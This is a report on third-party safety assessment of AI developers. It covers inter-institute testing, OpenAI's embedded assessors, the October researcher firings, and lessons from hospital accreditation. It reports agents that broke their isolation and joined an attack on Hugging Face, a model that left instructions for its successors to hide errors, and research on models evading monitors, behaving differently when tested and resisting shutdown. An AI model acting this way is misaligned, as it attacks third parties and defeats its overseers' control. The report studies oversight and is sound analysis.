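Temperature mattered for only one model. On one benchmark, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. (The list of key findings swaps the two models, but the detailed results consistently show that E's score fell.) This is probably because F could choose only from the 64 most likely next words or word fragments at each step, while E had no such limit. The same temperature therefore allowed much more randomness in E's output than in F's.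 Institutes that agree on one setting may still be running different tests if they leave related settings at their defaults.

The exercise's finding about text limits may not hold for newer models. Agents solved almost no additional tasks when the limit doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the units in which models process text. By mid-2026, however, UK AISI was reporting that raising limits on computing power changes how capable agents appear and how difficult a task they can solve. Testers who keep a limit that made little difference in 2025 could therefore miss much of what newer models can do.

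The exercise also exposed a risk of using identical tests. If every institute runs the same faulty task, they will all agree on a score that is too low, so low variance between laboratories does not show that the scores are correct. One task's instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues point out that the affected tasks could still be solved by other routes, so the faults did not necessarily cause all these failures.

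### Testing once, and what developers changed

If institutes could rely on each other's results, a developer would not need to repeat the same test for every government. In February 2025, Scale AI announced an agreement with the American institute under which a developer could have its model tested once and choose to share the results with institutes in other countries.

This would save developers time, but it would also hide the variance between laboratories. In the example with five institutes, every government might receive C's score of 53 without learning that B would have reported 69. Sharing also leaves room for assessor shopping. Each government would need good reasons to trust the tester, as regulators in other industries do when they recognise each other's audits.

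The partnership's best-known product is Scale's chemistry test, DualChem, which FedScoop described as the first benchmark to come out of the partnership. As a common set of questions for government testers, DualChem is closer to the network's exercises than to a single result that many governments accept.

The network's exercises gave developers little reason to respond, because they tested models that were already public and the later reports concealed which results belonged to which model. The American and British institutes did give Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before release. But the clearest improvement a developer has credited to an institute came from the later American testing of ChatGPT Agent, which found specific flaws that OpenAI could fix. A score of 45% on a set of hacking tasks may inform a release decision, but it doesn't identify a specific flaw to fix.

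## OpenAI's four embedded assessors, November 2026

The government institutes tested finished models, mostly from outside the companies that made them. An embedded assessor works inside the developer and can also study how a model behaves during training and how staff use it before release. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* notes that until recently developers called in outside reviewers only after training, shortly before a launch. That is late to catch a problem that arose in training, and those reviewers never see models that a company uses internally but doesn't release.

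Training records can also reveal whether a developer gamed a test. TecnoAndroid cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, a safety organisation, who gives the example of a test for whether a model resists shutdown. A model trained to do well on that test gets the same score as one that really accepts being shut down, and only someone with the training data can tell them apart.

### From short visits to four agreements

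METR piloted embedded assessment at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. Two months later it published the results of a broader exercise. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses developers as organisations rather than judging one model at a time. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Developers also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, the developer approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

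In July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine its internal records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end.

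Each of the three investigators would have had to read about 3,900 items a day to cover all 70,000 in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators could still establish the scale of the incident, but their conclusions about what the agents involved in it were trying to do deserve less confidence. More access would not have helped much without more time or better tools.

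Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI's staff accompanied on site. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the assessors found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, but they have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

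On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that they include time for the company to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if it were published early, but it makes less sense for a finding about how the company makes decisions, which nobody could exploit.

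In October, METR said it wanted to study the worst plausible behaviour of a developer's agents, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

### Four sets of terms

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire builds tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table compares the four agreements with OpenAI, and a dash marks a term that nobody has reported. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.

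| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring training runs and correcting unwanted behaviour | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
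| People and duration | Six people for four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | – | – | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Payment | – | – | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Main audience | The public | OpenAI's researchers | – | OpenAI and the public |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | – | One report, on released models only |
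| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | – | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The fullest account is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly and helps readers judge how limited the assessment was. Transluce also intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

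Goodfire's role differs from that of the other three assessors. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's work and will use it to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire supplies expertise that the developer lacks and does not judge the developer's claims. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the company may still find it awkward to criticise a client that recently tried to buy it.

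### Apollo's four claims and METR's training run

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model's attempts to get round the controls on itself or on later models:

1. Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
2. Models do not resort to it even under demanding tests and red teaming.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI was using models internally.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning could be detected.

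Apollo plans one report on the first claim and another on the other three.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's earlier finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo would want to know whether the model received higher rewards when it did this. OpenAI has agreed to share the relevant code, the data, and the results of training runs, including the rewards and the available reasoning.

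The second and third claims depend on the fourth. A clean record means little if the monitoring would have missed subversion anyway. Suppose that $q$ is the probability, before anyone looks, that a model has attempted subversion, and $d$ is the probability that monitoring would reveal an attempt. If monitoring reveals nothing (and never raises false alarms), the probability that the model has attempted subversion falls to

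$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

With $q = 0.2$, a clean record lowers the probability from 20% to about 2% if $d = 0.9$, but only to 15% if $d = 0.3$. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models can behave differently when they know someone is testing them, which is a reason to expect a low $d$ for some tests. Records of internal use avoid part of this problem because the model is doing ordinary work.

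METR starts from a training run instead of a list of claims. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of monitoring.

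The two assessments overlap most on Apollo's first claim, because both examine what happened in training. METR's experiments to elicit bad behaviour are close to Apollo's second claim, and METR's planned work on monitoring is close to the fourth. METR covers little of the third claim, because its first phase examines a training run and not the use of models inside the company. Subversion is only one kind of misaligned behaviour. METR would be interested in a model that exploits a faulty scoring program, but Apollo would be interested only if the model was also undermining a control.

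Apollo and METR could easily reach different conclusions. Suppose Apollo's selection of models includes one from METR's run, the run produced a million transcripts, and ten of them contain attempts at subversion. If Apollo receives a random 50,000 transcripts, the chance that its sample contains none of the ten is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If METR can search all million with a tool that catches 80% of attempts, it should find about eight. If Apollo's sample does miss all ten, Apollo would report no sign of subversion in the training records while METR would report several attempts, and both would have described their own evidence correctly.

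The sample may not be random either. OpenAI will give Apollo "relevant" training data and records of behaviour that its monitors have flagged. If OpenAI staff use those monitors to decide what is relevant, Apollo's evidence will leave out whatever the monitors miss. Apollo can run its own tests on checkpoints, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a rare behaviour may not recur in those tests.

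METR's and Apollo's findings might be compatible even if both studied the same ten transcripts. A model can attempt subversion during training without being rewarded for it, so METR could find attempts while Apollo correctly concludes that training did not encourage them. The findings would conflict if METR found that the model earned higher rewards by undermining a monitor. That would count heavily against Apollo's first claim, even if Apollo had read many harmless transcripts.

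Transluce's work bears on the second claim. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception, Apollo can't rely on good results from those tests and will have to depend more on its own. But Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, so if it found that a test fails on one, it couldn't tell readers of Apollo's report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, so it could notice a conflict with Apollo's report that the public couldn't see.

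Dividing the work by claim, as OpenAI has partly done, saves the assessors from repeating each other's tests. It also leaves few results that can be checked against each other, unless Apollo and METR can compare the records behind their findings.

### What an assessor may publish

Much of what an embedded assessor learns will come from conversations, which Apollo's agreement treats differently from documents and test results. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was not working for two weeks while staff were using an unreleased model.

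1. **Permission to talk.** If OpenAI has approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo can discuss the matter. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.
2. **Attestation.** Apollo can't publish the engineer's account on its own authority. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, which is a formal statement by the company confirming the information. If OpenAI gives one, Apollo can publish the information.
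3. **Independent evidence.** If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still publish the finding if it can establish it in another way. For example, the monitoring records might contain a two-week gap.
4. **Reporting the refusal.** If Apollo has neither an attestation nor independent evidence, it can't publish what the engineer said. It can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. Here, it might report that it could not confirm its third claim for the whole period.
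5. **Redaction.** OpenAI may then ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the report, including evidence behind a conclusion. It may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

A reader could therefore learn that Apollo doubts a claim without learning why. The published report would not show whether OpenAI had declined the attestation because the engineer was mistaken, because nobody could confirm the account, or because the account was accurate and embarrassing.

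Some of this is reasonable, because employees can be wrong, and an attestation protects readers from rumours and the company from false accusations. The third step also makes a conversation useful even when Apollo can't quote it, because the engineer has told Apollo where to look. But this works only if Apollo can get the records. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a claim about intellectual property was sincere.

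Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and may request redactions. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. Transluce can also tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

On this point, the November terms are better than the summer terms, which did not let METR and Redwood independently disclose redactions. OpenAI can still keep evidence out of a report, but Apollo and Transluce can say that it has done so and whether the omission matters.

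### Objections and replies

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI has not given the assessors the access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his September promise of "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Apollo also wants employee-level access, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide, and calls its pilot an ambitious first step.

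OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, since access can be deep on a few questions and still much narrower than an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made three specific objections:

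- **Scope.** She called the assessors' access very narrow. Apollo's covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed.
- **Contact with staff.** Only two of the four assessors seem to be able to talk to employees, and only to approved ones. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that they can seek official statements about things they learn informally.
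- **Internal messages.** None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another.

The assessors' lack of access to messages may matter more than the list of approved contacts. Messages from the time show what employees thought before anyone asked, whereas employees in an interview know an outsider is listening. Messages also contain personal matters and trade secrets, so a company has ordinary reasons to protect them. Narrower access, such as a search for messages about one incident, would avoid much of that problem.

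OpenAI must also approve every Transluce employee who takes part in the assessment, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Reuters has reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, which is a reasonable fear when people move easily between organisations. But a developer could use the same screening to exclude a critic. Transluce could guard against this by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and why.

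Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company can set different conditions for each investigator and has the final say on much of what they examine. OpenAI says access depends on what each evaluation needs. That explains why METR gets the records of one training run and Transluce gets a set of tests, but not why Transluce may publish results only about released models. Unequal terms also make the assessors' reports harder to compare, because any difference between their findings might come from what OpenAI let each assessor see.

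Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements even though they fall short of Altman's pledge of 12 September. He considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that no one was forcing OpenAI to do any of this. ITPro puts more weight on political pressure. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. California's attorney general sued the company in the same week, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge, because it cited the accord instead. The second assessment by Transluce is some evidence against a retreat, but it is only planned so far.

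TecnoAndroid also reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, think permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has tested this. An observer might have noticed that supposedly isolated agents were talking to one another, but OpenAI's own staff were already there and did not stop the attack in time. Observers would have needed either better tools or the authority to halt a test, and none of the reported terms gives them that authority.

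### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic made its pledge first, but OpenAI appears to be ahead in running a programme with several assessors and some published terms. TecnoAndroid writes that OpenAI seems to be the first to have acted on the idea, though OpenAI was not first if short pilots count, because METR had already worked inside Anthropic in March.

On 5 November, after the pledge, METR released another publication about Anthropic, an assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems by themselves. NPR lists the assessment among the achievements of outside evaluators and doesn't present it as a product of an embedded programme. The assessment shows that an outside assessor can publish an alarming conclusion about a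 developer that cooperates with it, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's embedded programme will add.

There is little to compare so far. Transluce was to start work at OpenAI only in early December, and Apollo had not announced a start date. METR is the most likely source of a comparison, because it has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. But if Anthropic lets METR see more than OpenAI does, METR may well find more problems at Anthropic, and readers could wrongly conclude that Anthropic is less safe.

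### The October dismissals

Embedded assessment depends on employees who are willing to explain things to outsiders. About six weeks before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

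Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

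Wang wrote that other people had left OpenAI under suspicious circumstances before, and that the remaining staff would conclude that raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups could cost them their jobs. In a joint letter of 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and protect open discussion between its safety researchers and external ones.

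OpenAI denies all of this. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covered and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the letter that models need to stay monitorable, and said many of OpenAI's researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

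Both accounts of the firings involve contact with outsiders. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The dispute is about whether the contact broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the firings. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the former employees can't easily prove that they did not share something. Mowshowitz notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believe the researchers. Those outsiders have not seen the evidence, so their opinion is a better guide to OpenAI's reputation than to what happened.

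Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among the four assessors it announced in November. The scope was smaller than METR had proposed, but no public evidence connects that to the dismissals.

The case is relevant to ownership of quality, in which staff treat safety as their own job. Wang and 1,385 others had recently signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She estimated that the signatories made up 8–10% of the staff at frontier AI companies. Her rough estimate suggests that many employees cared about safety without an assessor asking them to. Such employees are also likely to be an assessor's best sources.

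If employees come to see talking to an assessor as a career risk, they may leave it to the people the company has officially assigned. Some might also stop looking for problems they would have to report. Clear rules could have the opposite effect, because an employee on an approved list knows that talking to the assessor is allowed. The former employees said that their dismissals were already having a chilling effect on colleagues, but there is no public measurement of how willing OpenAI's staff were to speak before or after October.

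The embedded assessors could supply part of that evidence by reporting how many employees approached them, how many of those employees OpenAI added to the approved list on request, and how many lost interest once they learned that the company had to be told.

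## Hospitals under several assessors: ownership and motivation

Hospitals have had several assessors at once for decades. Accreditation bodies check them against lists of standards, government inspectors visit, insurers ask for data, and magazines and nonprofits publish ratings for patients. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed the doctors and nurses who work under these assessments. Their studies provide evidence on ownership of quality, but they cover what staff think much more than what happens to patients.

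### Ratings with few shared winners

J. Matthew Austin of Johns Hopkins and his colleagues compared four American hospital ratings, using data from July 2012 to July 2013. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *National Hospital Rating Systems Disagree on Best and Worst Hospitals* (2015), of the 844 hospitals that were high performers in at least one rating, only 10% were high performers in another, and none was in all four. NEJM Journal Watch notes that no hospital was a low performer in all three of the systems that identify poor hospitals.

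The 10% figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. One of the four ratings is a list of only 100 hospitals, so the other three together must include at least 744 that are not on that list. Lists of such different lengths can't match closely even if the raters agree about quality.

*Hospital Rating Organizations’ Quality and Patient Safety Scores* (Badr, Nahle and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing two ratings that each have five levels, the American government's star rating and the letter grade from the nonprofit Leapfrog. The two agreed only a little more than they would have by chance. They differed for 70% of 2,384 hospitals, and by at least two levels for 25%. If each rating had assigned the same set of scores to hospitals at random, they would have differed for about 76% of hospitals, and by at least two levels for 35%.

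Austin and his colleagues thought that different aims and measures largely explained the disagreement, according to the American Hospital Association's *Study national hospital rating systems share few common scores* (2015). Leapfrog concentrates on safety, for example, while *U.S. News* includes deaths within 30 days and a hospital's reputation among doctors. But Badr and colleagues also found disagreement on measures with the same name. *U.S. News* and Healthgrades gave different ratings for 30-day survival after a heart attack at 47% of hospitals. Leapfrog recorded surgical objects left inside patients at 198 hospitals and Healthgrades at 444, with only 164 in common. Some of these differences may arise because the raters used data from different periods and groups of patients. As with company safety ratings, the raters differ in how they measure as well as in what they cover.

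A hospital manager who reads all four ratings learns little about what to improve. Badr and colleagues found that managers at three Dutch teaching hospitals criticised rankings as volatile and badly designed, but worried about their reputation and invested in the rankings anyway. The hospitals introduced forms and information systems, trained clinical staff to record indicators, and standardised care so they could collect the data.

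### When assessment weakens motivation

People are intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake. In the 1970s, the psychologist Edward Deci and others began to test whether outside rewards weaken this motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan later combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Rewards reduced people's willingness to continue a task once they were free to choose, by 0.40 standard deviations when given for working on the task, 0.36 for finishing it and 0.28 for doing it well. A reduction of 0.40 means that the average rewarded person was less willing to continue than about two-thirds of unrewarded people. Positive feedback made people more willing to continue.

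In Deci and Ryan's explanation, people react to what an intervention means to them. They stop seeing the activity as their own choice if the intervention feels like control, but it can strengthen their motivation if it feels like useful information about how well they are doing.

*Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) extends this idea from rewards to commands, regulations and punishments. It gives the example of a patient who neglected her blood pressure medicine despite her doctor's warnings, but began to take it regularly after a new doctor asked what time of day would suit her best.

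They also put the idea into the economists' model of a principal and an agent. The agent chooses a level of performance $P$, which brings the agent a benefit $B$ and a cost $C$. If the principal increases its intervention $E$, the agent's best level of performance changes by

$$\frac{dP^*}{dE}=\frac{B_{PE}-C_{PE}}{C_{PP}-B_{PP}}$$

The denominator is positive because each further unit of performance costs the agent more and brings less benefit, so whether performance rises or falls depends on the sign of the numerator. $C_{PE}$ is the change in the cost of performing slightly better. It is normally negative because intervention makes it more costly to neglect the work, which Frey and Jegen call the disciplining effect. $B_{PE}$ is the change in how much the agent values performing slightly better. It is negative when intervention crowds out intrinsic motivation and positive when intervention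 strengthens that motivation, which they call crowding in.

If $C_{PE}$ is −0.5 and $B_{PE}$ is −0.2, the numerator is 0.3 and performance rises even though the agent's motivation has weakened. If $B_{PE}$ is −0.8 instead, the numerator is −0.3 and performance falls. Survey evidence that nurses are demoralised therefore doesn't show that their patients get worse care. Performance is more likely to fall in work that no outsider measures, because no disciplining effect makes up for the lost motivation.

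Psychologists disagree about how common crowding out is. A rival review in 1994 concluded that the harm from rewards was limited and easy to prevent. *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, by some of the same researchers, defended that view. Deci, Koestner and Ryan objected that the 1994 review had included dull tasks, for which people had no intrinsic motivation to lose.

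This matters for hospitals because filling in a form about a patient's blood sugar is dull. If assessment crowds out any motivation, it is the motivation to care for patients well, but the experiments didn't test whether paperwork weakens motivation for other tasks. They also mostly rewarded individuals, whereas an accreditation body judges a whole hospital, and a nurse may gain nothing from the result.

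### Four schemes in Flanders

*A decade of commitment to hospital quality of care* (Van Wilder, Brouwers and colleagues, 2021) traced outside assessment at every acute-care hospital in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Mergers reduced the number of these hospitals from 62 in 2008 to 53 in 2019. The authorities encouraged voluntary accreditation by a foreign body, public reporting of quality indicators, and payments linked to quality. The Flemish government also carried out mandatory inspections.

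Only 13% of the hospitals had gained accreditation before 2016, but all but one had by the end of 2019. In 2017, more than 40% had an accreditation audit and over 90% published indicators. Some hospitals had three inspections in one year, occasionally at the same time as an accreditation visit.

By 2019, hospitals were complaining of "quality fatigue", and about ten had said they would abandon accreditation. Van Wilder and colleagues write that people seemed to regard the schemes as separate, although the government had promoted them together. This is their interpretation, since their staff survey asked only about accreditation, but the overlapping visits support their view that nobody had coordinated the schemes.

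A hospital manager might drop accreditation because the staff are exhausted, or because it no longer brings any prestige. Nearly all hospitals had it, so it had stopped distinguishing one from another. Every score reported from one of the two main accreditation bodies was between 90% and 98%.

Of the 467 people who answered the survey, 34.5% viewed accreditation positively, 36.2% were neutral and 29.3% viewed it negatively. But 58% of the 119 doctors were negative, compared with about 20% of everyone else. Nearly half of the board members, quality staff and middle managers were positive. The researchers advertised the survey in a medical newspaper and on social media, so doctors with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

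Crowding-out theory would explain this gap if doctors experience accreditation as control over their work while quality staff experience it as support for theirs. An unequal workload would explain it too. A doctor who dislikes accreditation doesn't necessarily feel little ownership of quality, because some doctors may dislike it because they care about quality and think the forms miss what matters. Van Wilder and colleagues recommend letting staff help design future schemes so that they can claim ownership of quality, but their study didn't measure ownership or patients' health.

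### Burden and joy in work

In *Perceived Burden Due to Registrations for Quality Monitoring and Improvement in Hospitals* (2020), Zegers, Veenstra and colleagues studied how much data staff had to record at three Dutch hospitals. Between March 2017 and June 2018, they reviewed documents, observed staff, interviewed 21 doctors and nurses, and analysed survey answers from 326 people, most of them nurses.

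Twenty-four bodies asked these hospitals for data, including inspectors, insurers, accreditation institutes, professional associations, patient groups and the hospitals' own boards. A department had to report on 91 indicators on average, calculated from 1,380 separate pieces of information. Of the indicators, 47% went to more than one body, but the bodies' definitions and timing differed. In one case, a professional association wanted a combined figure for high and low blood sugar, while the health inspectorate wanted only the low values, so staff had to prepare two figures.

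Only a quarter of the indicators were mainly for improving care, and staff thought 36% were useful for that purpose. Staff spent a median of 40 minutes of each working day recording data, but a few people spent much longer, which raised the average to 52 minutes.

The researchers then compared this burden with what they call joy in work, which includes intrinsic motivation and a sense of autonomy. People who spent more time recording data were no less motivated than their colleagues, and the same was true of people who often recorded data they considered unnecessary (data that made little sense to them). But people who often recorded data they considered unreasonable (data that nobody should have expected them to record) had a slightly lower sense of autonomy and slightly lower intrinsic motivation.

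This partly supports crowding-out theory. A sense that demands were unfair mattered more than the number of minutes spent on them, as expected if control harms motivation. But people who saw no use in the data were no less motivated than others, which doesn't fit the idea that useful information strengthens motivation.

Both links with unreasonable demands were weak. The correlation with intrinsic motivation was −0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The survey also took place only once, and people who had already lost interest in their jobs may be quicker to call a request unreasonable.

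The interview responses were more negative than the survey responses. Doctors and nurses said that recording data took time away from patients and from improving care. One doctor said an incident report could take 45 minutes, and by then the incident no longer seemed so bad. Some staff ticked boxes automatically, and one nurse said that registration had no effect on motivation because they left half of it undone. Assessors who ask for too much may therefore get worse data, even if motivation doesn't fall.

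Staff can also see the same scheme as control and as help. Huusko, Vuohijoki and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and staff perceptions of a quality assurance system*, held seven focus groups at a Finnish private hospital that was preparing for accreditation. About 20 people took part, some of them twice. One participant described the scheme as "brought in from the outside, without it having any relevance to my work". Others expected clear written responsibilities to motivate them more and protect patients. The hospital's new owner abandoned the scheme, so these views were mostly expectations.

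The owner considered moving to a different standard, and staff thought they could reuse most of their work for it. This suggests that some preparation for one assessor is also useful for another, at least when their requirements are similar.

### What staff do when they choose the priorities

In Lagos, Nigeria, hospital teams chose their own improvement projects with help from outside partners, as part of a programme to reduce deaths among mothers and newborns and improve patients' experience. For *Influence of context on quality improvement priorities* (2022), Olaniran, Oludipe and colleagues interviewed 45 people and read 140 meeting reports from 28 clinics and hospitals in the programme.

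A second partner was assessing the same hospitals and had its own improvement plan. One state-level interviewee said that the hospitals used the same team for both partners, and that at some point the team had to decide whether to develop its own ideas or follow the second partner's plan. The second partner's assessment counted towards joining the state health insurance scheme, which gave the team a strong reason to follow that plan. But the account comes from one person outside the hospitals, and Olaniran and colleagues don't report how often teams faced this choice or what they chose.

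The study also includes evidence in favour of outside pressure. A member of one hospital's team said that seeing results and being scored by the state were both part of the motivation. Staff who feel that they own quality can also work on the wrong problem. When teams chose freely, they often picked easy projects, and a state-level interviewee recalled teams working on the hospital kitchen while patients were dying. About halfway through, the programme's leaders began to demand that teams bring their data, and used it to question such choices.

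Flexible rules don't guarantee much change either. In 2017, Norway introduced a regulation that let hospital managers choose their own measures to reduce risk. *Linking resilience and regulation across system levels in healthcare* (Øyri and Wiig, 2022) reports the views of 39 regulators, inspectors and hospital managers on the regulation. All three groups welcomed the flexibility, but the inspectors and managers disagreed about the impact of inspections, and the researchers found no change in how hospitals managed or treated patients. If supportive rules strengthen motivation, we would expect some improvement, although the interviews took place less than three years after the rules began.

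### Outside pressure and measured results

The strongest evidence that outside assessment helps comes from Suñol, Vallejo and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of quality strategies on hospital outputs*. They surveyed 389 hospitals in eight European countries and sent independent surveyors to 89 of them to record what they found, so the results depend less on what staff say about their own work.

Suñol and colleagues combined nine kinds of outside assessment, including accreditation, inspection and peer review, into an index of external pressure. Hospitals under more pressure did better on safety, attention to patients' needs, and services for patients from abroad. They did not do significantly better on clinical care in any of the three kinds of ward studied (maternity, surgery and internal medicine).

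The safety result is less impressive than it sounds because the surveyors checked things that an accreditation body is likely to check too, such as locked medicine stores, identity bracelets, hand rub dispensers and clear fire exits. A hospital that has prepared for accreditation should therefore do well. Locked medicine stores may well protect patients, but the study didn't measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

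Clinical care was more closely related to the wards' own quality work. In internal medicine, the wards' use of performance indicators and clinical guidelines accounted for 71% of the variation in clinical results. This fits the idea that ownership of quality matters more than outside pressure where patients receive care. But the same surveyors recorded both the wards' methods and their results, so a good impression of a ward could have raised both scores. The researchers also picked the 89 hospitals from the top and bottom quarters of an earlier quality index, which makes correlations stronger than they would be across all hospitals.

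None of these studies shows that outside assessment caused better or worse care. Well-managed hospitals may be more likely both to seek accreditation and to provide good care. Van Wilder and colleagues describe the evidence for such schemes as scarce and mixed, and say that researchers have neglected the combined effect of several schemes. Both crowding out in hospitals and the claim that assessment improves patients' health therefore remain plausible but largely untested.

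### How far this applies to AI developers

The Dutch finding about inconsistent definitions applies most directly. Two assessors who ask a developer for the same test with different settings create extra work, just as the two Dutch bodies did by asking for different blood sugar figures. Perceived unfairness may matter too, since a safety researcher may accept long hours preparing for a sensible test but resent a short form that someone else should have filled in.

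Assessment burdens hospitals and AI developers differently. Dutch nurses recorded data every day, while many AI assessors run their own tests or read published documents. But the demands AI assessors do make fall on fewer people. A hospital can spread the work across hundreds of nurses and specialist quality staff, whereas only a handful of people at a developer may understand a particular training run, and every outside question about it goes to them.

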